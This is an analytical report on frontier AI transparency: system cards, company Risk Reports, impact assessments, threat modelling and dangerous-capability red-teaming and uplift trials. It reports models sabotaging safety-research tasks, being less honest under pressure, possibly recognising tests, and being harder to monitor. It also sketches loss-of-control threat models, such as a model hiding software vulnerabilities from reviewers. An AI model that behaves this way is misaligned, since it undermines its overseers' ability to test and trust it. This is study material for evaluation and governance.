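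In the card, Anthropic also says it no longer trusts a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. It worries that automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not, and it plans to drop the test from future cards. Without that explanation, a reader could have taken the model's poor result, a full pass on 1 of 10 pathogens, as good evidence of safety. The explanation bears directly on the validity test, unlike an ordinary results table.

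### From a score to a decision

The card sets numerical alert levels for its tests on known biological weapons. On two long virology tasks, a score above 0.80 counts as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. These results now have little effect on Anthropic's choice of safeguards, because it already assumes that its recent models could significantly help someone with basic technical training and applies the matching safeguards. This is sensible when the tests are uncertain, since people could die if Anthropic wrongly judged a model safe, whereas unneeded safeguards would cause some inconvenience.

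The harder decision is whether a model meets Anthropic's second threshold, which requires that it can stand in for the rare experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short, citing its lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. These are good reasons, but a reader can't tell how many ratings of 4 would have reversed the conclusion.

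The same problem came up with the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November card that the model had not crossed this threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' plans without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and they gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without knowing that, outsiders cannot check the decision, even if it is correct. Mowshowitz thinks most such decisions turn out well, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

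### What Risk Reports add

A system card covers one release, so it can miss dangers that come from a company's models and practices taken together. In 2026 Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports, under a revised policy that calls for one every three to six months. They cover all its public models, and internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these reports go beyond system cards by assessing overall risk and giving the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. They found no other frontier company that did this in a structured way.

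Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is 186 pages long, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The *Risk Report* makes its case on misaligned models in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and another is that harm from known misalignment would probably be low. It then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This layout makes the case easier to criticise, because a reader who rejects one claim can see which conclusions depend on it.

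The August report also contained bad news about Anthropic's own practices. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months the company did not have these filters on exchanges with contractors who give feedback on its models. Anthropic downgraded a verdict from its February report as a result. Capability tests on a new model would not have found this gap, because it lay in how the company ran its systems.

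The report was less candid about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Unusually, the policy sets a numerical threshold for this speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI doing the research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor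 of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, thinks progress has since passed the threshold. The public wording was defensible as a best estimate, but it left out the doubt that mattered most for a decision. METR's correction came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the Risk Report describes.

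METR could make that correction because it had seen the private report and much other internal data. Other outside reviews have had less information and have relied largely on the company's own evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part, but did neither. For the September system card, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

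### Grading the cards

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, took a different approach and read one card closely. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models. They concluded that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. However, Anthropic disclosed more than the other two companies about how its models compare with rivals' and about test material that had leaked into training data.

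Simula was most critical of the card's emphasis. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test it. The model was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input. OpenAI reported comparable declines for GPT-5.5. Anthropic included the Mythos 5 results in the card, but in Simula's view it gave them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Placement matters in a document this long because many readers will stop after the summary. Anthropic did better in its September summary, which states that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and may be harder to monitor.

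Simula also objected to a safeguard in the June models that reduced performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models appears to record a change to this safeguard in a changelog dated two days after release. The new version passes such requests to an Opus model instead. Updating a card after release can make it more accurate, provided that readers can see what changed.

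Close reading takes time, so other researchers have tried to automate it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Software searched public sources, and three language models then voted on whether the information on each topic was detailed, superficial or absent. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gap was in information on deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

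These scores are an easy way to find missing topics, but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Weapons and cyber risk are worth 5 points each out of 100, so a developer that published nothing on either could still get 90%. A detailed account of a badly designed test would also get full marks. Mamirov and colleagues contrast their method with Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose May 2024 edition used information that developers supplied. Asking developers can uncover facts that a web search would miss, but it depends on their cooperation. Both methods measure disclosure, so a developer could score well on either with a model that was too dangerous to release.

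### Missing cards and downloadable models

Some developers publish far less than the three that Reed and colleagues compared. In spring 2025, some companies had released no report on their flagship model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests to allow a useful comparison. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation in the model card for DeepSeek-V3, and only a cursory one for Alibaba's Qwen-2.

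Even a card that appears on release day can be late, because staff may have used the model for weeks by then. SC Media reported that by August 2026, Anthropic's researchers were making heavy use of a more capable successor to Mythos 5. The Risk Report described this successor as "Model 2", so the public learned of it before it had a card. Reporting on a schedule has a real advantage here, because a model can do damage before release.

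Missing information is a bigger problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had fields about safety, but only 106 came with an acceptable-use policy. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thorough its documentation was, so demand from users doesn't seem to improve documentation.

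Cards for 256 of the models contained words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, compared with 183 for harmful bias. These are keyword counts, and a card can mention biological weapons without reporting any tests. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often gave only general warnings, without explaining how the developer had tested the model or what made its safeguards fail.

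Chae and colleagues also point out that a model card may not show which other models shaped the new one. Suppose the hiring company downloads a model that a small firm trained partly on the output of a larger one. If the card doesn't mention the larger model, the company can't tell where the new model learned to refuse dangerous requests, or what other behaviors it picked up. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that would record which models and data shaped the new model, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in realistic tests of misuse. The card would help honest users choose and monitor a model, but someone who wants to misuse one can ignore it. Developers should therefore have the results of tests without safeguards before they decide whether to publish the weights.

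### How far secrecy explains the gaps

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Someone could learn from a realistic question about making a pathogen more dangerous, and a published question may end up in training data, which would spoil the test. A precise account of how testers got past the safeguards could help attackers. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest publishing one sample question, with parts blacked out if necessary. They also counted a criterion as met if the developer said it had left something out because it was sensitive and a third party vouched for the missing material, but seven criteria still went unmet.

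Some of the omissions would be hard to defend on security grounds. An attacker learns nothing useful from experts' average score, the number of test runs or how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Disclosing what result would have changed the developer's conclusion seems just as harmless in most cases.

Developers also keep information secret because of rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect Anthropic's business, but they may also serve safety, since faster rivals could make the whole field more dangerous. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Bowen and colleagues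 recommend a similar approach for sensitive test results, with full details going to government bodies that can verify them.

These arrangements make secrecy more tolerable, but so far they depend largely on the company's consent. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its policy requires outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. The need for secrecy also doesn't fully explain what Anthropic left out in August. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings in November, but the public still learned that its models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. If that possibility was safe to publish in November, it was probably safe to publish in August, and readers could have used the information sooner.

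## Do impact assessments reach catastrophic misuse and loss of control?

Developers publish a system card after they have decided to release the model. An impact assessment should come earlier, while a manager can still change or drop the plan, and it starts with the people a system might harm. The early timing and the focus on affected people would both help with frontier risk, if the assessment can cover weapons and loss of control.

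### How an assessment works

Suppose a Canadian federal department wants to rank job applicants with the hiring company's model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions the department's officials must answer. They first describe the project, including why they want automation, what would happen without it, and which needs of "clients" (the people the department makes decisions about) it will meet. They also explain how they will confine the system to those needs.

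Officials then state whether the project serves disadvantaged groups, whether it creates barriers for people with disabilities, and which clients would be worst affected. They rate the harms on four-point scales, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". They give separate ratings for rights and freedoms; for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; and for health, economic interests and the environment. A hiring model, for example, might get a high rating for economic interests and a low one for the environment. Officials also rate how long the effects would last and whether they are reversible. They must justify each choice in writing.

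The last questions cover safeguards, such as a record of each decision and a way for rejected applicants to appeal. The score then determines who must approve the system. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level III system needs approval from the department's top official and a Level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At both levels a human must make the final decision about each client.

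ISO/IEC 42005 has similar steps but leaves more room for frontier risk. According to ISO, it covers effects on people and societies from a system "and its foreseeable applications". Organisations document the system's capabilities, unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. A frontier developer could list "helps a user make a pathogen" under misuse without any change to the standard, but it would still have to find out whether the model can do that.

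European assessments differ mainly in what triggers them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess any handling of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before starting. Few frontier processes have such a firm requirement to consult an outside body. But the requirement applies to risks from handling personal data, which instructions for growing a pathogen rarely contain.

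Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. These are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that ranked nurses with the hiring company's model would have to describe how and how often it will use the model, who will be affected, how they could be harmed, and who will oversee the model's use. The assessment covers the hospital's own use of the model, so the hospital would have no reason to examine how the underlying general-purpose model could help a terrorist.

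The Council of Europe's HUDERIA, a voluntary method, is broader and comes closest of the three to addressing frontier risk. It covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, and assessors consider both how likely and how severe a harm is. However, Ziosi and colleagues find that tools of this type don't clearly specify the dimensions to assess, such as well-being, fairness and safety, so organisations are unsure which to apply and how.

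### A biological weapon on the form

Canada's form is the easiest to try out on a general-purpose model because its questions and scoring are public. The example harm here is help with a biological weapon. The form covers only administrative decisions, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The poor fit is not the Canadian government's fault, but it shows where a frontier developer needs something else.

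The project description is the first problem, because the developer can't confine the model to a known set of needs. The only question about attackers is whether malicious actors might exploit the system, "for example, fraud for financial gain". The answer is "yes" whether someone attacks the department by tricking a benefits system into paying out or uses a chatbot against other people by getting laboratory advice from it. There is no follow-up question about who the attackers are, how skilled they are or what the model adds to their abilities.

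The harm ratings are even harder to fill in, because they concern the effects of "the decision". A chatbot's answer to a virology question isn't a decision about a client, and the eventual victims aren't clients either. Even if an assessor treated the answer as the decision, the user would still have to understand it, obtain materials, produce the pathogen and release it before anyone died, and the form has no space for these steps or their likelihood. The assessor could rate a typical answer, which is harmless, or the worst imaginable one, which could cause irreversible harm, but the worst-case rating would apply equally to a good microbiology textbook.

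Even the worst impact ratings would have a limited effect on the score. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scoring, the impact section is worth at most 52 of the 169 risk points, three fewer than the section on data. A model given the worst answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score about 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". To reach Level IV, it would need about 77 more points for things like its use of personal information. A real model would pick up some of these, for instance because its reasoning is hard to explain. Adding up points is reasonable for a hiring tool, since poor data often causes unfair results, but it is a bad way to treat a harm that would be unacceptable whatever the other answers were. If nobody had tested whether the model could help with a weapon, the rule for unknown answers would lower the score further.

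The assessment is no better suited to loss of control. Officials state whether they have a process for granting and revoking people's access to the system, and whether the system connects to other IT systems. They don't have to work out what the system could do with those connections if it acted against instructions. The directive also excludes systems in test environments, so it wouldn't cover incidents during evaluations, like the break-in at Hugging Face.

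### What threat modelling adds

Threat modelling is a computer security method for working out who might attack a system, what they want and what steps they would need to take. A frontier developer can use it to fill most of the gaps in the impact assessment form. The developer starts with a person who wants to cause harm, lists the steps from that person's first question to the resulting deaths, and works out where the model would help.

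OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses threat models to determine which dangers the company tests for, and its risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons depend on the attacker's skill. Tiers 1 and 2 resemble the "low" and "high" levels of OpenAI's 2023 scale, but Tier 2 now measures the model's help against a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. At Tier 3, the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one without human help. An assessor using these tiers must therefore specify an attacker, a goal and a baseline, whereas Canada's form has a single yes-or-no question.

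Writing out the steps also helps a developer decide what to test. Suppose an attacker must plan an attack, acquire materials, produce the weapon and release it, with success rates of 50%, 20%, 10% and 50%. These numbers are invented. The chance of completing all four steps is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

If a model made planning certain to succeed, the total would double to 1%. If it raised the success rate for production from 10% to 40%, the total would quadruple to 2%. A step that already works half the time can't become more than twice as likely to succeed. The developer should therefore test most carefully whether the model can rescue failed laboratory work, and less carefully whether it can summarise well-known papers. The calculation is crude, because people who succeed at one step are probably more likely to succeed at the next, and nobody has reliable figures for any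 step. But a developer can often identify the hardest step without precise figures.

An assessment of loss-of-control risk treats the model as the attacker. The developer considers which systems the model can reach, what it could do there and whether monitoring would catch it. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that can hide vulnerabilities in software well enough to pass expert review. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. This caution is appropriate because we know roughly what a terrorist wants, but a model's aims may be unclear even to the people who trained it.

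Threat modelling also depends on knowledge that a company may not have. OpenAI says its threat models for nuclear weapons remain unfinished because nobody can fully study the development of these weapons outside a classified setting. Threat modelling also cannot reveal attack routes nobody has thought of. OpenAI allows for some of this uncertainty by treating the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends scenario planning for advanced AI in the Canadian government and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

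### What a frontier developer can keep

A developer that replaces the questions about harm with threat modelling can keep much of the rest of the impact assessment. The most useful part to keep is probably the practice of writing down a judgement before making the decision. Canadian departments must publish their final assessment before a system goes into production. OpenAI likewise documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and includes foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. One such condition might be a new tool that lets the model operate laboratory equipment. If staff write this down in advance, they will find it harder to dismiss the risk when the tool is introduced.

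Canada's process is stricter than OpenAI's about who decides. When a system scores high, the team that wants it can't approve it, and at Level IV the decision is made outside the department. OpenAI's justification draws on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate", so the company can decide without outside experts.

Naming an owner also carries over easily. The Canadian form has a space near the top for the name of the Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the programme. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed also requiring this official to approve the completed assessment before publication. People tend to read a document more carefully if their name is going on it. At a frontier developer, the owner's signature would mean little without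 the power to delay a release.

Consultation is harder to transfer. The department can find job applicants, unions and disability groups, but a pandemic could affect everyone. Older standards already look beyond a product's users. Ziosi and colleagues cite an example about self-driving cars from the engineering body IEEE, in which the affected parties include pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers. A developer assessing a biological threat would want public health and biosecurity specialists to judge whether its threat model is realistic. Members of the public can't help much with that, but they have a strong claim to be heard on how much risk is acceptable, since they would bear it. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that would inform thresholds for acceptable risk, though they find that methods for involving affected people are limited or underused.

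The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends that departments consult affected groups, where possible, on the review of systems at Levels II to IV. Expert reviewers must hold a suitable security clearance or be able to get one. That requirement may be worth copying for weapons risks, because a reviewer without clearance might see only the harmless parts of the evidence.

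### Manipulation as a shared problem

Harmful manipulation concerns both impact assessments and frontier risk assessments. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference, and lists it with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Canada's impact assessment form has a rating for effects on people's autonomy, and HUDERIA covers damage to democracy.

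Officials who rate effects on individuals could easily miss the harm when a network of AI-run accounts changes the result of an election. If a million people vote and one candidate leads by 8,000, the network can reverse the result by persuading 5,000 of the leader's supporters to switch, since each switch moves the margin by two votes. Only one voter in 200 has switched, and none of them has suffered much individually. Capability testers could miss the harm too, because each message might be ordinary political persuasion that an honest campaign would also ask the model to write.

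OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. Its framework has three tiers for each of the other categories but none yet for manipulation, and OpenAI suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. There is a good argument for monitoring, since the harm from an influence operation often comes from the number of fake accounts and the lies about who runs them, which a developer can see only when people use the model.

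Voters may already be reading the messages when monitoring begins, though, and a country can't easily rerun an election. A developer also can't monitor copies of a model that people have downloaded. What it learns after release could lead it to restrict the model later, but can't affect the decision to release. Ziosi and colleagues consider capability thresholds poorly suited to harms that don't show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights. They cite one proposal for thresholds on deception and discrimination, and other researchers who doubt that such harms translate well into risk-management terms.

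An older impact assessment could be more useful against influence operations than it is against weapons. Before release, the developer could identify upcoming elections and vulnerable groups, consult people who run elections, and decide how many coordinated accounts would lead it to cut off a customer. These steps would give monitoring a defined purpose. The developer would still need a threat model, because the people behind an influence operation will try to look like separate, genuine users.

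### What happened to New York's hiring audits

A well-designed assessment can still achieve little if organisations avoid it or nobody checks it. New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence on this. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. A bias audit is narrower than an impact assessment, but researchers have counted how many employers published one and examined what was in it.

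For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. They found that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The study doesn't establish that most of the others broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. To comply, one company had chosen not to use such tools for New York jobs, so a missing audit can also mean that the law changed an employer's behaviour.

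The law also sets no limit on how much bias an audit may reveal. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, the usual warning level. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld worse results. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Posting a bad ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so an employer's lawyers may consider a fine of up to $1,500 a day for not posting the smaller risk.

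Even the posted audits were often incomplete. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 they could find by November 2024. They found that for many tools, the ratio between groups' selection rates could fall below 0.8 once they included applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 rejected applicants didn't state their sex and all were women, the tool selected 42 of 120 women, or 35%, and the ratio drops to 0.70.

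City officials rarely caught such problems. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement and found it "ineffective". Three quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Agency staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

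These figures don't predict how many frontier developers would comply with a similar duty. There are far fewer frontier developers than employers, so a missing report is easier to notice, and a rule based on computing power leaves less room for argument about who must write one. Most of the employers also rented their tools from vendors, and neither they nor their auditors typically had access to the training data. A frontier developer, by contrast, can test its own model as thoroughly as it likes. The studies also don't show whether the law made hiring fairer, and Wright and colleagues say the law's design makes this impossible to know.

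The incentives are more comparable. A developer that publishes evidence that its model helps people build weapons could be helping future victims sue it, much like an employer that publishes a bad impact ratio, so it has a similar reason to publish only favorable results. Checking the developer's assessment would be harder than checking the employer's. New York's inspectors missed most of the potential problems in documents based on a simple division, and a regulator reading a biological threat assessment would have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

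## What changed when red-teaming turned to dangerous capabilities?

Most of the changes to red-teaming follow from the fact that it matters more whether testers tried hard enough when they are looking for dangerous capabilities than when they are looking for faults in a finished product. A red team that finds 40 ways to make a chatbot produce abuse is useful even if it misses ten others, because engineers can fix the 40. But if a team fails to get help with a weapon from a model, that is evidence of safety only if the team would probably have succeeded with a dangerous model.

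### From counting failures to measuring ability

In the older procedure, testers receive a product nearly ready for release and a list of outputs it shouldn't produce, such as slurs, stereotypes or someone's home address. They try prompts until one produces a listed output, then log the prompt and the reply. The developer counts the failures, retrains the model or adds a filter, and reruns the successful prompts. If they no longer work, the developer considers the problem fixed.

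More than 2,000 members of the public took part in red-teaming at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. Each had 50 minutes to try to make chatbots from several developers misbehave, for example by stating a falsehood as fact or revealing a hidden credit card number. Participants needed no special training, which suited the purpose, since people from different backgrounds notice different stereotypes. But someone who knows no virology can't tell a working laboratory protocol from one that only looks plausible, so the same crowd would be little help in judging whether a model could assist with a biological weapon.

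The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, takes a different approach to dangerous capabilities. According to its 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, evaluators start with a threat model and turn its steps into tasks, usually safe substitutes for the real thing. In a "capture the flag" challenge, for instance, a model must find a piece of data hidden in a target computer. Domain experts check that success on the substitute is informative about the real danger. If the imagined attacker is a novice, the prompts should resemble a novice's, and may be taken from recorded sessions with real novices.

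To test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A refusal, which counts as a pass in the older red-teaming procedure, is closer to missing data in a capability test because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. UK AISI asks developers for such a "helpful-only" model and for the ability to switch off the filters around it.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. Evaluators rewrite prompts, adjust the model's settings and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. They also build software that lets it search the web, manage files or check its own work. UK AISI said in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

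Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model would get half of a type of question right on average, whatever the prompt. If evaluators try 50 prompts on the same 20 questions, the best prompt will probably score about 75% by luck. On 20 new questions, it would score around 50%. UK AISI therefore uses separate tasks for elicitation and for the final test.

A score also needs a baseline, which might come from experts, novices or other models. For human baselines, evaluators must decide how long people get, whether they can use the internet and how to keep them motivated. The last steps are setting a threshold and making the decision it triggers. In 2024, UK AISI was still working towards defining in advance which results would count as exceeding each threshold.

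Much of red-teaming has stayed the same. Testers still think like attackers, many still come from outside the company, and they still log what they try. UK AISI also kept open-ended probing by experts, who in one version give the model a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. The larger changes are the specialist knowledge that testers need and the use of controlled trials to find out whether a model changes what people can do.

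### What uplift trials have found

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial, with access to a model as the treatment. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one that Amazon ran on a frontier model before release. Most of the 527 participants had some relevant coursework but no degree in the field. Participants had to play an invented attacker and plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. For the nuclear attack, the attacker was a smuggler of nuclear material who had $75,000. For the other three types, he was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

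Some participants planned with only a search engine, and others had the model from the start. A third group planned without the model, then used it to revise their plans on a second day. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

The researchers had decided beforehand that material uplift meant a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the grading scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In the chemical part of the trial, experts rated 69% of the model's instruction as expert level or better, yet its users showed no material uplift. A tester who had only read the model's answers would probably have judged the chemical risk to be higher than the trial results indicated.

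Amazon also acted on the result. It trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem, updated its content filter and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This meets the decision test more clearly than most published evaluations do. However, Amazon ran the second test with the new safeguards in place, so it doesn't show what someone could do after removing them.

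Nobody carried out any of the plans, so experts had to guess which ones would work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a study that avoided some of this guesswork by putting 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

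Of the 77 people with models, four (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) without them. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The models showed signs of helping modestly. People with models got further on average, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

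This was a surprise, because models were already beating experts on written biology tests. A researcher who helped run the trial reports that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). The trial is good evidence that such scores overstated what novices could do with the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are more capable and more familiar to users. In the trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem.

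The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR researcher therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether developers' quick tests for each release can be trusted. Between trials, a model might be more dangerous than the quick tests suggested, and this could go unnoticed for months. That may be tolerable if the developer can tighten safeguards later, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

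Some studies use cheaper designs. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for tasks done at a computer, which avoids the need for a laboratory but leaves out the manual skills that Hong and colleagues tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller study, in which ten people using the developer's new model, Beam, and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3, had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero.

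The developer acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant, but still concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. Ten people are too few to support that conclusion. If a model enabled one novice in ten to succeed, a group of ten would contain no successes about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The study was only one input to the developer's assessment. It could have revealed a very large effect, but it couldn't rule out a smaller one that would still matter if thousands of people had the model.

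### How developers' tests differ

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had disclosed about their tests by late 2025 and found large differences.

| Developer and model | Biological tests | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Long virology tasks, laboratory troubleshooting and evasion of DNA-order screening, with separate tests of help for advanced research | 23 private challenges, and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines |
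| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Questions on five stages from idea to release, laboratory troubleshooting, and outside tests by SecureBio | Capture-the-flag challenges, five simulated-network scenarios, and an outside assessment |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multiple-choice tests, and open-ended questions from experts | Capture-the-flag challenges at three levels, and eight challenges on key skills |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Existing tests of knowledge and laboratory protocols | One knowledge test and one test of the model as an agent |
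| Meta, Llama 4 | Expert-designed tests, with no method disclosed | Challenges based on threat modelling, with few details |
| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6, Alibaba Qwen3-Max | None described | None described |

Anthropic's cyber tests were among the most demanding, but its scaling policy had no formal cyber threshold at the time. Google DeepMind had one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the early warning for it.

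Cyber tests have become harder since then. ExploitGym, which OpenAI was using in July 2026, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Models also work for longer without help. In some of Anthropic's recent cyber tests, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours. Biological tests now focus more on how people use a model. An early trial by the research organisation RAND, which Gupta and colleagues cite, had only 15 teams and used models from summer 2023. It found no significant difference between teams with and without a model.

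Feffer and Sinha warned in 2024 that red-teaming could become "security theater". The charge fits an exercise that specifies no particular attacker and no result that would change a decision. It doesn't fit Amazon's trial, which specified both in advance and led the company to change its model. The charge is harder to dismiss for Meta's biological tests, because outsiders can't tell what the testers did. The Beam study falls in between, because the developer disclosed the weaknesses of its test but drew a stronger conclusion than the test supported.

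### What outside evaluators get

Developers can answer some of these doubts by letting outsiders test their models. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time. They find that evaluators often get too little of each. Many evaluators can only send prompts and read the replies. With deeper access, they could fine-tune the model or examine its internal activity, which might reveal abilities that prompts would miss.

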